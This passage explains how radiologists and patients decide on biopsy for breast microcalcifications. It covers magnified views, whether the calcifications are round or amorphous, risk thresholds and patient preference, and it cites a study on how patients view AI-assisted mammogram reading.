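In this example, getting the magnified views first avoids 500 benign biopsies without missing a cancer. The software can suggest the views, but the radiologist has to decide from them whether the specks are round or amorphous, and radiologists often disagree about this. The radiologist also has to ask about the patient's history, because an earlier breast cancer would greatly raise her risk.

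Suppose the specks are round and the patient's risk of cancer is 2.5%. Biopsy is the usual recommendation, but the decision is close enough that her preferences matter. If she would want a biopsy only at a risk of 4% or more, she could reasonably choose follow-up in six months. Past experience can affect such choices. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, people with a previous abnormal mammogram were much more willing to have further tests when the AI recommended recall and the radiologist did not (odds ratio 10.69, 95% confidence interval 2.47 to 46.29).

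If the calcifications are amorphous and the risk of malignancy is 20%, the patient's dislike of biopsy would no longer be a good reason to wait. The doctor should clearly recommend a biopsy, although she can still refuse it.
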